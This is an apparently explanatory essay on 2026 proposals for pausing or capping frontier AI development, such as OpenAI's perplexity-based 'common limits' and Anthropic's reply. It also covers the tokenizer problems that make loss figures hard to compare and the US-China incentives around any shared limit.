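An agreement could in principle slow every company at once, so that none had to fear losing its place. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that they attached many conditions. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms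 that outsiders could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause or who would settle disputes.

Under these offers, a Chinese company such as Moonshot or DeepSeek could prevent an American pause just by continuing to develop models, even if its models were some months behind. China therefore matters more to American restraint here than under Anthropic's scaling policy, where an American competitor is enough to remove the duty to delay.

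OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for "common limits" on development that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

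Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

When the loss *L* is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7.

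But companies cannot compare their loss figures directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. A model that divides the passage into 130 tokens has an average loss of 0.7 per token, while one that divides it into 182 has an average of 0.5. If the limit were 0.7, the second model would appear to be well past it when the first had only just reached it. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but a limit that included China would also need an agreed set of texts in English and Chinese.

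Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The measure covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, so he argues that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

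GLM-5.3 shows how serious that gap could be. Its gains in hacking all came from further training on GLM-5.2's base model, so the two models would count the same under a limit on loss from the first stage of training. A Chinese or American company could stay under the limit and still release a much more dangerous model.

The exchange was a small race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki accepted that his figures would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. About two weeks after Pachocki's post, Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". Here a company quickly followed a rival's example and gave that as its reason, though both companies are in San Francisco.

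It is too early to judge Chinese companies by their response to the proposal. DeepSeek's risk policy appeared on 3 December, three days after Altman and Brockman's post, but it restricts releases rather than training and was almost certainly in preparation before the post. A Chinese developer would respond more clearly by publishing its own loss curve or accepting a limit on training.

Chinese companies are in one respect easier to check than American ones. When a developer publishes the weights of a base model, anyone can run it on a chosen text and calculate its loss without the company's help. Outsiders can't do this with models that a company keeps internal, and a limit on development has to cover internal models too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed independent evaluators from several organisations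 at Anthropic, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

Chinese companies might gain from a shared limit. If they are four months behind and keep advancing at the same pace, a six-month wait at the limit would let them catch up. If they were 18 months behind, American companies could wait six months and still be a year ahead. Anthropic's wish for a larger lead therefore makes some sense as preparation for a pause. But it also follows that Chinese companies have a reason to accept a limit while the gap is small, and Washington has a reason to put it off until the gap is larger.
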